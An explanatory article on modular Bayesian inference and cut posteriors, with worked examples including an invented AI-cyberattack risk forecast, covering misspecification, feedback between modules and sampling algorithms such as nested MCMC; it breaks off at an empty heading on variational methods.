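# Modular Bayesian inference for combining misspecified sub-models in AI risk forecasting

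## Why can one faulty part spoil a joint risk estimate?

Modular Bayesian inference is a set of statistical methods for models assembled from separately built parts, some of which are trusted more than others. Ordinary Bayesian updating fits all the parts at once, so a mistake in one can distort the estimates in the rest. Modular methods restrict which parts can influence which. The best known, the cut posterior, stops a doubtful part from having any influence on a trusted one. Statisticians developed these methods for problems such as drug dosing and air pollution, and forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar structure.

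An AI risk forecast usually has to cover a chain of events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two linked tasks, which are laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. On this view, a capability test score is an input to a risk model and a poor measure of risk by itself. A forecast of losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, might need separate estimates of what an AI system can do, how often criminals use that ability in successful attacks, and what each attack costs. The people who run capability tests rarely hold the incident records, and insurers hold the loss data separately. Each part therefore tends to have its own data and assumptions, which makes it a *module*, meaning a part of a larger statistical model with its own likelihood,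 prior and usually its own data.

An error in one part of such a chain can affect the estimates both after and before it. If the capability estimate is too high, the harm estimate will be too high as well. Less obviously, a faulty harm module can distort the capability estimate. When a forecaster updates the whole chain at once, data about harm also change the estimate of capability, and how they change it depends on what the harm module assumes.

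### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity, called a parameter, with a probability distribution over its possible values. The *prior* is that distribution before the data come in. The *likelihood* gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the parameter. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution.

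In an invented example, φ (phi) is the chance that an AI system completes a certain step of a cyberattack. To keep the arithmetic short, φ can only be 0.2 or 0.6, and the forecaster starts with even odds. Testers run the step five times, and the system succeeds three times. That result has a probability of about 5% if φ is 0.2 and about 35% if φ is 0.6. The second figure is 6.75 times the first, so the odds on 0.6 are now 6.75 to 1, a posterior probability of 87%.

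### How information runs backwards

A graphical model is a drawing of a statistical model, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever depends on it directly. The smallest drawing that contains the problem has two modules. Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, gives it in this form, except that Plummer writes θ for η:

```
Z  <---  φ  --->  Y  <---  η
```

Z is the first module's data, here the five test runs, and Y is the second module's data. φ is the *shared parameter*, which both modules need, and η (eta) is a parameter found only in the second. Real models have many more nodes. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) shows how to define modules and trace the influence between them in any model that can be drawn with arrows that form no loops.

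The arrows show how the model generates data. They do not limit where information can flow once the data are in. Anyone who observes Y learns something about everything upstream of it, including φ:

p(φ | Z, Y) ∝ p(φ | Z) × p(Y | φ)

The left side is the distribution of φ under the *full posterior*, the ordinary Bayesian posterior from all modules and all data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the posterior from the first module alone. The second is the *feedback term*, the probability of the second module's data at each value of φ, averaged over the prior for η. Y affects the distribution of φ only through this term.

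A second module in the invented case uses real-world data. Criminals are known to have tried the same step 20 times, and victims have reported 4 successes. The module's builders assume that η, the share of successes that victims report, is 1. Under that assumption, 4 reports in 20 attempts are about 809 times more probable if φ is 0.2 than if it is 0.6. The feedback term outweighs the test results, and the probability that φ is 0.6 falls from 87% to under 1%.

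Suppose that victims report only one success in three. Then a system with φ at 0.6 produces 4 reports in 20 attempts on average, which matches the records. The test results and incident records are both correct, but the forecaster is almost certain of the wrong answer. Checking the second module against its own data would not reveal the error, because φ = 0.2 fits the incident records perfectly.

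The same arithmetic shows why people want joint updating. If the builders had set η to one third, those 4 reports would have *raised* the probability of the value 0.6 from 87% to 98%.

### What a wrong model converges to

*Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) calls a model *misspecified* when no value of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The invented case meets this definition because, with η stuck at 1, different values of φ fit the tests and the incident records, and no value fits both. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) uses a more practical test and counts a model as misspecified when the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. The mathematics below requires the stricter first definition, though the practical test is appealing because every model is a little wrong.

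The width of the posterior generally doesn't reveal that a model is misspecified. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows much as it would for a correct model, but it concentrates around different values.

That place depends on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. Write p\*(y) for the true probability of an observation y, and q(y) for the probability that the model gives it at some parameter value. Then

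KL(p\*, q) = ∫ p\*(y) log [ p\*(y) / q(y) ] dy

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Suppose one parameter value has a divergence of 0.30 and another has a divergence of 0.35. Each new observation then adds, on average, 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first. After 200 observations, the data favour the first by about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1, so the posterior has nearly eliminated the second even though both values are wrong.

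*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the parameter values that minimise this divergence from the truth. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) covers the posterior's large-sample shape for both correct and misspecified models, and drops the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood is concave and the prior is log-concave. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes exceptions in simulations where the posterior settled on a blend of several parameter values because the blend came closer to the truth than any single value could.

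The closest value need not be the one the forecaster meant. Imagine a harm module in which 99 incidents out of 100 cost $1,000 and the remaining one costs $1 million. The forecaster wants the cost of a typical incident, and models costs as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an unknown centre and a standard deviation fixed at $10,000. For a normal model of this kind the closest centre is the true average, which is $10,990. So the posterior closes in on a figure eleven times the cost of a typical incident. (A forecaster who wanted total losses would be happy with the average, so whether this counts as an error depends on what the parameter was for.)

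The stated uncertainty is wrong too. After 10,000 incidents, the posterior's standard deviation is $100, but the average of 10,000 such incidents varies from sample to sample by about $1,000. According to Bochkina's review, the posterior's width under misspecification generally doesn't match the estimate's real sampling error. This matters in a chain of modules because the posterior's width determines how much weight one module's data get relative to another's.

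### A large biased sample against a small sound one

Jacob and colleagues work through an example from *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009). The first module has 100 unbiased measurements of φ, whose true value is 0. The second has 1,000 measurements that all share the same bias η, whose true value is 1. Every measurement also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The modellers know that the second sample may be biased, but they underestimate how much. Their prior for η is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true bias is ten standard deviations from the prior mean.

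In the simulated data, the sound sample averaged about 0.06 and the biased sample about 1.04. The formulas for normal distributions then give these estimates of φ.

| Data used | Prior standard deviation of the bias | Estimate of φ | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound sample only | – | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Both samples | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Both samples | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In the second row the posterior is narrower than in the first, and the true value lies about seven standard deviations from its centre. The prior makes a large bias unlikely, so the calculation assigns only about half of the gap between the two samples to η and moves φ to cover most of the rest. Jacob and colleagues also scored how well each distribution predicted the reliable measurements (scores nearer zero are better). The first module alone scored −144.5 and the full posterior −165. The prior for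 φ, which uses no data, scored −151.4, so adding the second module made the predictions worse than using no measurements.

Overconfidence about the bias, more than the size of the biased sample, gives the biased points their weight. With the tight prior, the 1,000 biased points count for about as much as 91 sound ones, and adding more could never take that above 100. When the prior standard deviation is 1, as in the last row, the same 1,000 points hardly move φ.

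Strictly speaking, this model is not misspecified, because φ = 0 and η = 1 would reproduce the data, and enough additional sound measurements would eventually bring φ back to 0. When the likelihood is wrong, more data may not correct the estimate. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) shows that when the second module is grossly misspecified, the full posterior does not concentrate on the true φ even as data accumulate, while the posterior from the first module alone does. With milder errors, the two posteriors can be centered at nearly the same value, the full one is narrower, and it is unclear which to prefer. Suspecting that a module is imperfect is therefore not enough reason to ignore its data.

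A joint estimate can suffer even when only part of a sample is bad. Nott and colleagues simulated 100 groups of ten measurements each, under a model in which the groups' true averages scatter around zero with a variance of 2. They then placed one group's average at 10, about seven standard deviations out. They wanted to estimate the spread of measurements *within* that group, which its ten measurements can inform without any assumption about how group averages are distributed. Across 100 repetitions, the full posterior gave a less accurate estimate of that spread than the within-group data alone, because the faulty assumption about averages had fed back into the estimate.

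### Where the problem first arose

Researchers in several applied fields faced this problem before AI forecasters did. In drug modelling, one module describes what the body does to a drug and another describes what the drug does to the body. Jacob and colleagues report that researchers generally consider the first better understood, so some keep measurements of the drug's effects from altering the estimates of its concentration. Air pollution studies combine monitor readings with records of illness and death, and Liu, Shaddick and Zidek (2016), in *Incorporating High-Dimensional Exposure Modelling into Studies of Air Pollution and Health*, write that exposure estimates should rest on the monitors and not on health counts. More recently, Huang, Brown and Shin (2026), in *Short-term health impacts of air pollution in Canada*, estimated exposure in 20 Canadian census divisions without the health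 data and then used 50 sampled versions of it in the health analysis, though the reason they give is easier computation, not distrust of the health model. In climate science, Rougier (2008), in *Comment on article by Sansó et al*, discusses a fast statistical substitute for a slow climate model. The 426 available runs of the slow model are very informative about the substitute, but modellers trust the link between the model and the real climate least, so Rougier would fit the substitute to the runs alone. Rougier calls this "cutting feedback", a term credited to Nicky Best, and concedes that it violates the coherence that Bayesian updating is meant to guarantee.

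## What is a cut posterior, and how does it stop feedback?

A cut posterior estimates the shared parameter φ from the first module alone, and uses the second module's data only to estimate η. It suits a model with one *trusted module*, whose inferences the modeller wants to protect, and one *suspect module*, which the modeller thinks is probably misspecified. In the invented cyberattack case, the test runs would form the trusted module, and the incident records would form the suspect module because using them requires a doubtful assumption about how many victims report.

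### Taking the full posterior apart

Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, define a module as a group of terms in the joint model. The trusted module consists of the prior p(φ) and the likelihood p(Z | φ). The suspect module consists of the likelihood p(Y | φ, η) and the prior for η, which they write as p(η | φ) because it may depend on φ. The full posterior is proportional to the product of all four terms:

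p(φ, η | Z, Y) ∝ p(φ) p(Z | φ) × p(η | φ) p(Y | φ, η)

The trusted module's terms multiply to something proportional to p(φ | Z), the posterior from the first module's data. The suspect module's terms need one more step. Hold φ at some value, say 0.6. What remains is a prior for η times a likelihood for η, and that product equals the posterior for η multiplied by a normalising constant:

p(η | φ) p(Y | φ, η) = p(η | Y, φ) × p(Y | φ)

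where p(Y | φ) = ∫ p(Y | φ, η) p(η | φ) dη

Analysts can usually ignore a normalising constant, because it is the same for every value of the unknown. This one is the same for every η but changes with φ. It is the feedback term. Putting the pieces together gives an exact expression for the full posterior:

p(φ, η | Z, Y) = p(φ | Z) × p(η | Y, φ) × p(Y | φ) / p(Y | Z)

The denominator p(Y | Z) is a single number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Deleting the feedback term, and with it this number, leaves the cut posterior:

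p_cut(φ, η) = p(φ | Z) × p(η | Y, φ)

The cut posterior needs no rescaling, because p(η | Y, φ) integrates to one over η at every value of φ, and p(φ | Z) integrates to one over φ. Integrating over η alone leaves p(φ | Z), so this is the cut posterior for φ whatever the value of Y.

A cut stops the second module's data, Y, from informing φ by removing only the average of the likelihood p(Y | φ, η) over η, so Y still informs that module's own parameter, η. Deleting the whole likelihood would also stop Y from informing φ, but it would leave η at its prior. Plummer quotes the manual of OpenBUGS, a program for fitting Bayesian models, which compares its cut function to "a kind of valve" that lets prior information flow down but stops likelihood information from flowing back up.

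### Is the result still Bayesian?

Plummer describes the cut distribution as a valid probability distribution but not a true posterior. Dividing the full posterior by p(Y | φ) and rescaling gives the cut posterior, so Bayes' rule would produce it from a prior for φ proportional to p(φ) / p(Y | φ). Nobody can hold that prior, because it depends on Y, which they have yet to see. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) classes cutting as a non-Bayesian method, but an effective one when the modeller knows which module is faulty.

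Defenders of the cut posterior treat it as a separate method rather than an approximation to the full posterior. Frazier and Nott treat it as having its own justification, and cite work by Nicholls and colleagues that places cutting within a wider theory of belief updating. Cut posteriors can meet that theory's requirement of order-coherence, which means that splitting the data in two and updating in stages must give the same answer as updating once.

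Another argument is that a cut changes as little as possible. Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, cite a result by Yu and colleagues: among all joint distributions that leave p(φ | Z) untouched, the cut posterior has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full posterior. The proof is short. For any candidate distribution q, the divergence splits into two parts:

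KL(q, full) = KL( q(φ), p(φ | Z, Y) ) + average over q(φ) of KL( q(η | φ), p(η | Y, φ) )

Requiring q(φ) to equal p(φ | Z) fixes the divergence between the two distributions of φ. The average divergence for η is zero exactly when q(η | φ) equals p(η | Y, φ), and the resulting joint distribution is the cut posterior.

This argument is useful only to someone who already wants to leave p(φ | Z) unchanged. The usual reason to want this is distrust of the second module, but Song and colleagues give another. Many separate studies use the same published estimates of air pollution or future climate, and it would be odd for each health study to revise those estimates to fit its own patients. Plummer adds that a model can be easier to fit when φ depends on Z alone.

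### Four treatments of the same data

A small change to the cyberattack case makes the alternatives easy to compare. The test runs still give φ = 0.6 a probability of 87%, and victims still report 4 successes in 20 attempts. But the second module's builders are no longer certain that victims report every success. They assign a probability of 95% to η = 1 and 5% to η = 1/3.

Averaged over those two values of η, the probability of the 4 reports is about 0.209 if φ is 0.2 and 0.011 if φ is 0.6. The feedback term therefore favours 0.2 by about 19 to 1, which lowers the probability of 0.6 from 87% in the cut posterior to 27% in the full posterior.

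Both methods use the same probabilities for η given φ. If φ is 0.6, η = 1/3 is about 98% probable given the reports, because full reporting would have produced around 12 reports. If φ is 0.2, it is less than 1% probable. The cut posterior weights these two probabilities by the test-based probabilities of φ, 87% and 13%, which gives 85% for η = 1/3. The full posterior weights them by 27% and 73%, which gives 26%.

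| Method | Probability that φ = 0.6 | Probability that η = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 27% | 26% |
| Cut posterior | 87% | 85% |
| Plug-in estimate, with φ set to 0.6 | 100% | 98% |
| Y ignored | 87% | 5% |

A *plug-in estimate* fixes φ at a single value from the first module, here the more probable one, and then fits the second module as if that value were known. Like a cut, it stops Y from influencing φ. It also ignores the 13% chance that φ is 0.2, so it gives 98% for η instead of 85%. *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (Larin and Kowal, 2025) reports that plug-in estimation is the most common practice in studies that feed estimated air pollution into a health model. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) warns that it can understate the uncertainty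 in the second stage because it ignores uncertainty about the first-stage estimate.

For a forecaster who wants only φ, the obvious choice is to ignore Y altogether, which protects φ just as well as a cut. But a harm estimate also requires reporting rates, and the forecaster learns nothing about those without using Y.

If the truth is φ = 0.6 and η = 1/3, the cut posterior does well on both parameters. But if the true values are φ = 0.2 and η = 1, and the system got lucky in its five test runs, the cut posterior is badly wrong about both, because it attributes the low number of reports to victims not reporting. Collecting more incident records wouldn't help, since the cut stops them from changing the estimate of φ. A cut protects the trusted module from errors in the suspect one, but errors in the trusted module still affect the suspect module's estimates.

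### The biased-data example by hand

The example from Bayarri and colleagues, with Jacob and colleagues' settings, shows the same mechanism with continuous quantities. The true values are φ = 0 and η = 1. The 100 sound measurements average 0.06, and the 1,000 biased ones average 1.04. The priors are normal with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for φ and 0.1 for η.

The arithmetic is simplest in terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. When independent normal sources of information about a quantity are combined, their precisions add, and the combined estimate is the average of their means, weighted by precision.

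In the trusted module, the prior for φ has precision 1 and the average of 100 measurements has variance 1/100, or precision 100, for a total precision of 101. The estimate is (1 × 0 + 100 × 0.06) / 101 = 0.059, with a standard deviation of 1/√101, or 0.10. This distribution is p(φ | Z), which is also the cut posterior for φ.

The average of the biased sample differs from φ by the bias plus noise. The prior for the bias contributes a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, and the noise contributes 1/1,000 = 0.001. As a function of φ, the feedback term p(Y | φ) is therefore a normal curve with its peak at 1.04, a variance of 0.011 and a precision of 90.9.

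The full posterior is proportional to the product of the two curves. Its precision for φ is 101 + 90.9 = 191.9, its estimate is (101 × 0.059 + 90.9 × 1.04) / 191.9 = 0.52, and its standard deviation is 0.07.

For a given φ, the biased sample gives an estimate of 1.04 − φ for the bias η, with precision 1,000, and the prior on η has mean 0 and precision 100. Combining them gives p(η | Y, φ), a normal distribution with mean 0.909 × (1.04 − φ) and standard deviation 1/√1,100, or 0.03. The full and cut posteriors both use this formula and differ only in the values of φ they put into it. The full posterior's values, near 0.52, give a bias of 0.47, and the cut posterior's values, near 0.06, give 0.89.

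| Method | φ: estimate (standard deviation) | η: estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.52 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.07) |
| Cut posterior | 0.06 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.06 (none) | 0.89 (0.03) |
| Y ignored | 0.06 (0.10) | 0 (0.10) |
| True value | 0 | 1 |

The cut posterior's estimate of the bias is still too low, partly because a cut does not correct the suspect module itself. The overconfident prior for η remains in the second module and shrinks the estimate by about 9%.

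The standard deviations for η show what a cut preserves and a plug-in estimate loses. Frazier and Nott track this with the law of total variance, here taken under the cut posterior:

Var(η) = E[ Var(η | φ) ] + Var( E[η | φ] )

The expected conditional variance, 1/1,100 or 0.0009, is the uncertainty about η that would remain if φ were known. The variance of the conditional mean, 0.909² / 101 or 0.0082, is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing φ. So 90% of the cut posterior's variance for η comes from uncertainty about φ, which the plug-in estimate leaves out. The plug-in estimate's 95% interval for the bias runs from 0.83 to 0.95 and excludes the true value of 1, while the cut posterior's interval runs from 0.70 to 1.08 and includes it.

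The cut posterior also keeps φ and the bias η correlated. Higher values of φ go with lower values of η, with a correlation of −0.95. Treating them as independent would overstate the standard deviation of φ + η, giving 0.14 instead of 0.03.

### Why the overconfident prior does the damage

The full posterior splits the gap between the two samples almost evenly between φ and η because the prior for the bias η and the average of the 100 sound measurements both have a variance of 0.01. Moving η away from zero therefore reduces the posterior density exactly as fast as moving φ the same distance from 0.06.

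Under the full posterior, the point φ = 0.52, η = 0.47 has more than a trillion times the density of the true point, φ = 0, η = 1. Nearly all of that difference comes from the prior for η, under which a bias of η = 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. The hundred sound measurements fit φ = 0 very well, but they can't outweigh such a narrow prior.

Jacob and colleagues describe the failure as a change in what φ means. In the first module, φ is the centre of the sound measurements. In the joint model, φ also has to help explain the centre of the biased measurements, and with a bad prior for η it is no longer the centre of either set. They argue that using the same symbol in both modules is an assumption modellers should question.

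The full posterior's narrowness has a simpler explanation. With n₁ sound measurements, n₂ biased ones and a prior variance of v for the bias, the full posterior variance of φ is

1 / [ 1 + n₁ + 1 / (v + 1/n₂) ]

Neither sample's average appears in this formula. The standard deviation would be 0.07 if the two samples agreed perfectly, and it would be 0.07 if they were a thousand units apart. In a normal model with known variances, adding a source always narrows the posterior, even when that source flatly contradicts the rest. (Other models can behave better. If the noise level is unknown, for instance, a conflict between sources may widen the posterior.)

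### What there is to gain and lose

Bayarri and colleagues worried that Bayes' theorem can let suspect information have too much influence on the rest of an analysis. After some teaching examples, they turned to computer models of real processes, where modellers often have good reason to doubt one component. *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models* (Tan, Nott and Frazier, 2025) restates the argument that the biased-data example supports. The extra sample adds almost nothing to the estimate of φ if the modeller admits to knowing little about the bias, and it seriously harms the estimate if the modeller claims to know the bias is small and is wrong.

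If the prior standard deviation for the bias is 1, for example, the formula above gives all 1,000 biased measurements together about as much weight as one more unbiased measurement. They become valuable only when v is small, which is also when a mistake about the bias does the most harm.

Tan and colleagues tested a harsher version on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 sound measurements and 1,000 biased ones. The true bias was 5, and the prior on the bias had a standard deviation of 1. A 95% interval should contain the true φ in about 95% of datasets. The full posterior's interval contained it in 81%, and the cut posterior's in 94%. The root mean squared error in φ was 0.32 for the full posterior and 0.23 for the cut posterior.

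They then gave φ a bad prior, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, when the true value was 5. Coverage fell to 43% for the full posterior and 81% for the cut posterior. The cut didn't prevent the drop because the prior for φ belongs to the trusted module, and 20 measurements were too few to overcome it. Tan and colleagues respond with a modified cut posterior that also weakens the influence of the priors. At its most cautious setting, its intervals contained the true φ in every dataset, so they were wider than necessary, but its typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary cut.

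These results demonstrate the mechanism well, but they are a poor guide to how often cutting helps. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* points out that the original example favours the cut even when the bias is moderate. The study had to alter the example to make the comparison less one-sided, and in the altered version the full posterior had lower expected squared error when the contamination was small.

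In the example of Jacob and colleagues, the full posterior can still be more accurate than the cut posterior if the bias is small. With their sample sizes and priors, a true φ of 0 and a true bias of b, the full posterior's estimate of φ has an average squared error of about 0.003 + 0.224b² over repeated samples. The cut posterior's is about 0.010 for every b, so the full posterior is more accurate when b is within about 0.17 of zero. If the prior for the bias is right, b typically lies within 0.1 or so of zero, and cutting nearly doubles the average squared error. The case for a cut therefore depends on a judgement that the second module's stated uncertainty is badly wrong, as it is by design in this example.

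### When every module is right

Losing some precision in φ seems acceptable in exchange for protection against misspecification, but Larin and Kowal show that the effect on η can be much worse, even when the models contain no error.

In their setting, φ is a long list of unknown pollution exposures, one for each county, and Z holds an imperfect reading of each. Y holds the counties' health outcomes, and η is the slope that relates health to exposure. In the simplest version, each reading is the true exposure plus random error, and each outcome is a constant plus η times the true exposure plus noise. Let λ be the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences in exposure. When λ is one half, error contributes as much variation as the real differences do.

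Sampling from a cut posterior means drawing a set of plausible exposures from p(φ | Z), regressing the health outcomes on them, and repeating with a fresh set. Each draw combines information from a county's reading with random variation that represents the remaining uncertainty. Because the cut prevents the health outcomes from influencing the draws, this variation is unrelated to the outcomes and weakens the estimated association. As the number of counties grows, the estimated slope converges to λη. If λ is one half, the cut posterior concentrates around half the true harm from pollution.

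Adding more counties doesn't fix this, because each has its own uncertain exposure. The problem hardly arose in the biased-data example, because φ was a single number that had already been estimated fairly well from 100 measurements.

Feedback lets the full posterior avoid the dilution. If pollution raises mortality, a county with unusually high mortality probably had somewhat higher exposure than its reading suggests, and accounting for this restores the association. In this simplest model, even the plug-in estimate does better than the cut on average if it uses each county's posterior mean exposure, because it then converges to the correct slope. Across their wider comparisons, Larin and Kowal find that both the plug-in and the cut misstate the uncertainty, and they propose algorithms that approximate the full posterior using only draws from the first module.

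A modeller who mainly wants to estimate η therefore has to consider how well Z determines φ, as well as how far to trust the second module. If Z leaves φ very uncertain, a cut can bias the estimate of η even though it carries that uncertainty through to η.

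## How is a cut posterior computed?

Drawing φ from p(φ | Z) and then η from p(η | Y, φ) gives a sample from the cut posterior. This is enough when both draws can be made directly. In most models η can't be drawn directly, and the standard workaround gives wrong answers when applied to a cut.

### Where the integral comes from

In terms of the priors and likelihoods that a modeller writes down, the cut posterior is

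p_cut(φ, η) ∝ p(φ) p(Z | φ) p(η | φ) p(Y | φ, η) / p(Y | φ)

The denominator is the feedback term, an integral over η that rarely has a closed form. An exception is when the prior for η is *conjugate*, meaning that updating it on the data gives a distribution of the same family. The full posterior is proportional to the numerator alone, so computing it doesn't require the integral, which becomes a problem only when the modeller removes the feedback.

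The usual method for distributions that are hard to sample directly is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which generates a long sequence of parameter values, each depending on the one before, whose long-run frequencies match the target distribution. The Metropolis–Hastings version, which *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) outlines, repeatedly proposes a new value and accepts or rejects it. If proposals are symmetric, the acceptance probability is the target density at the new value divided by the density at the old one, capped at 1. A constant factor in the density cancels from this ratio, so MCMC works without computing the normalising constant, as *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) points out. But p(Y | φ) changes with φ, so it does not cancel. Every proposed move from φ to φ′ would require the ratio p(Y | φ) / p(Y | φ′), which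 means computing two difficult integrals.

A reviewer of Plummer's paper suggested borrowing methods designed for likelihoods with unknown constants. *Stochastic Approximation Cut Algorithm for Inference in Modularized Bayesian Models* (Liu and Goudie, 2020) explains why these don't directly apply. Those methods simulate artificial data to cancel an integral over possible data, but in the cut posterior the data are fixed and the integral is over η.

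### The cut function and its three answers

OpenBUGS and a related program, WinBUGS, have a cut function that offers a shortcut. Both programs update one group of parameters at a time, given the current values of the rest. The update for φ normally uses its prior, the likelihood of Z and the likelihood of Y. The cut function omits the likelihood of Y from that update and leaves the update for η unchanged. Plummer calls this the naive cut algorithm and tested it on a study of human papillomavirus (HPV).

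The study covers women aged 55 to 64 in 13 countries. In country i, a survey of Nᵢ women found Zᵢ infected with high-risk HPV, and cancer registries recorded Yᵢ cases of cervical cancer over Tᵢ woman-years of follow-up. The two modules are

Zᵢ ~ Binomial(Nᵢ, φᵢ)

Yᵢ ~ Poisson(Tᵢ λᵢ), with log λᵢ = η₁ + η₂ φᵢ

The shared parameter φ is the list of 13 infection rates, and the quantity of interest is η₂, which measures how steeply cancer rises with infection. Plummer cuts the feedback because the straight-line relationship for log λᵢ is speculative. The full and cut posteriors for η₂ barely overlap. According to Frazier and Nott, the Poisson module is misspecified for these data, and this distorts the infection rates in the full posterior.

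Sampling φ is easy here because, with a uniform prior, each infection rate has a beta distribution given the survey, and a computer can draw from it directly. For η, Plummer tried three of OpenBUGS's updating methods, running two chains with each. Each method's two chains agreed, which is the standard sign that MCMC has converged, but the three methods converged to different distributions. The method that came closest to the correct answer was not the program's default, and Plummer could identify it only by computing the cut posterior another way.

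### Why the updating method changes the answer

The cyberattack case from the last section, with two possible values each for φ and η, is small enough to show the fault. Suppose a sampler draws a new φ from p(φ | Z) in each iteration, then proposes switching η to its other value and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The true cut posterior probability of φ = 0.2 and η = 1/3 is 0.1%, but the sampler's estimate converges to about 0.01%. If it proposes a switch in only one in ten iterations, its estimate converges to 9.9%.

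In ordinary MCMC, proposing fewer switches makes the sampler slower but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. The update for φ depends on the current η, so φ rarely moves to a value that makes Y implausible. With the cut function, φ is updated without regard to η, so η is often left at a value that suited the previous φ.

Plummer's general result starts from a pair (φ′, η′) that really does come from the cut posterior. After one round of naive updates, the new pair (φ, η) has density p_cut(φ, η) × w(φ, η), where

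w(φ, η) = ∫∫ [ p(η′ | Y, φ′) / p(η′ | Y, φ) ] K(φ → φ′) K(η → η′ | φ) dφ′ dη′

K is the probability density of a move under the chosen updating method. In ordinary MCMC, the likelihood terms in the update for φ cancel the fraction in square brackets. The naive algorithm omits those terms, so the fraction stays and w generally differs from 1. Because w depends on K, each updating method has its own limiting distribution.

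The weight approaches 1 if the new η hardly depends on the old one, or if φ moves only in tiny steps. The HPV sampler drew each φ independently of the last, so its steps were about as large as they could be. A Metropolis–Hastings correction would fix the problem in principle, but computing the correction requires p(Y | φ) again.

### Nested sampling and the tempered path

The most dependable general remedy is to finish sampling η before changing φ:

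1. Draw φ from p(φ | Z).
2. Hold φ fixed and run an MCMC chain for η until its starting point no longer matters.
3. Keep the final η together with that φ.
4. Repeat with a new φ.

Because φ is fixed within step 2, p(Y | φ) is a constant and cancels. Plummer calls this approach multiple imputation, after a method for filling in missing data, and others call it nested MCMC. The second module needs only draws of φ from the first, so the first module's owner can keep the data private. Plummer suggests that a cut posterior might represent the consensus of two people who observe different data and communicate through summaries. This algorithm divides the work in a similar way.

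For the HPV study, Plummer used 1,000 draws of φ to estimate the full distribution of η₂. A version with only 20 draws, combined by formulas that assume a normal distribution, got the centre and spread about right but was less accurate in the tails. Roughly 98% of the variance of η₂ came from differences between draws of φ, so a plug-in estimate would have missed nearly all of it. For the same reason, extra computing time is better used for more draws of φ than for more values of η per draw.

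Nested sampling has two sources of error: too few draws of φ and inner chains that stop too early. Carmona and Nicholls (2022), in *Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors*, call this "double asymptotics", because the result is exact only as the number of draws and the length of the inner chains both go to infinity. They point to a variant with coupled pairs of chains that removes the error from stopping early. It needs one complete chain per draw of φ, but the chains can run in parallel.

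Plummer's other remedy, the tempered cut algorithm, moves φ gradually. It divides the straight line from the old φ to the new one into m equal steps, updates η at each step, and keeps only the last η. With m = 1 this is the naive algorithm. In the HPV study, Plummer doubled m repeatedly up to 128, and the results appeared to stabilize between 64 and 128. Each new φ therefore required about a hundred updates of η. The user also has to check that m is large enough, in addition to the usual convergence checks. Plummer offers only a heuristic justification for the method.

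Liu and Goudie's algorithm replaces the separate inner chain for each φ with an auxiliary chain that estimates p(Y | φ) at a preselected set of φ values and builds a pool of η values. For each new φ, the main chain reweights the pool and draws η from it. Liu and Goudie prove that the samples converge to an approximation of the cut posterior in which η is rounded to a chosen number of decimal places. Under smoothness conditions, each extra decimal place cuts the bound on the rounding error by a factor of ten. The main computational burden is evaluating the likelihood across the pool for every new φ, which parallel computing can speed up.

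### Normal approximations

With enough data, p(η | Y, φ) is close to a normal distribution for any fixed φ. Frazier and Nott replace the inner chain with this approximation. For each draw of φ, they find the η that best fits Y, measure how sharply the fit worsens around that point, and draw η from a normal distribution centred there, with its spread set by that sharpness. The method requires one optimisation per draw of φ.

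They checked the method on the HPV study with 1,000 draws of φ. For a near-exact comparison, they generated 1,000 candidate values of η for each φ and selected one according to its posterior weight. The error, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other), was 0.004 for η₁ and 0.062 for η₂. The second figure is small relative to the cut posterior for η₂, which spreads over several units in Plummer's plots. The combined distribution of η was visibly skewed even though each piece was normal, because the pieces had different centres and spreads.

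A cruder version approximates φ and η together by a single normal distribution. Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under their conditions, where n is the sample size. The approximation needs very little compute, just one optimisation per module and a curvature calculation, but it can't reproduce skewness, so it missed the skew in the HPV results. It also fails if the second module's likelihood changes in jumps as φ varies. In a study of job training and income, where the second module sorted people into five groups by a score from the first, it would have left out the uncertainty about φ altogether.

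### Variational methods

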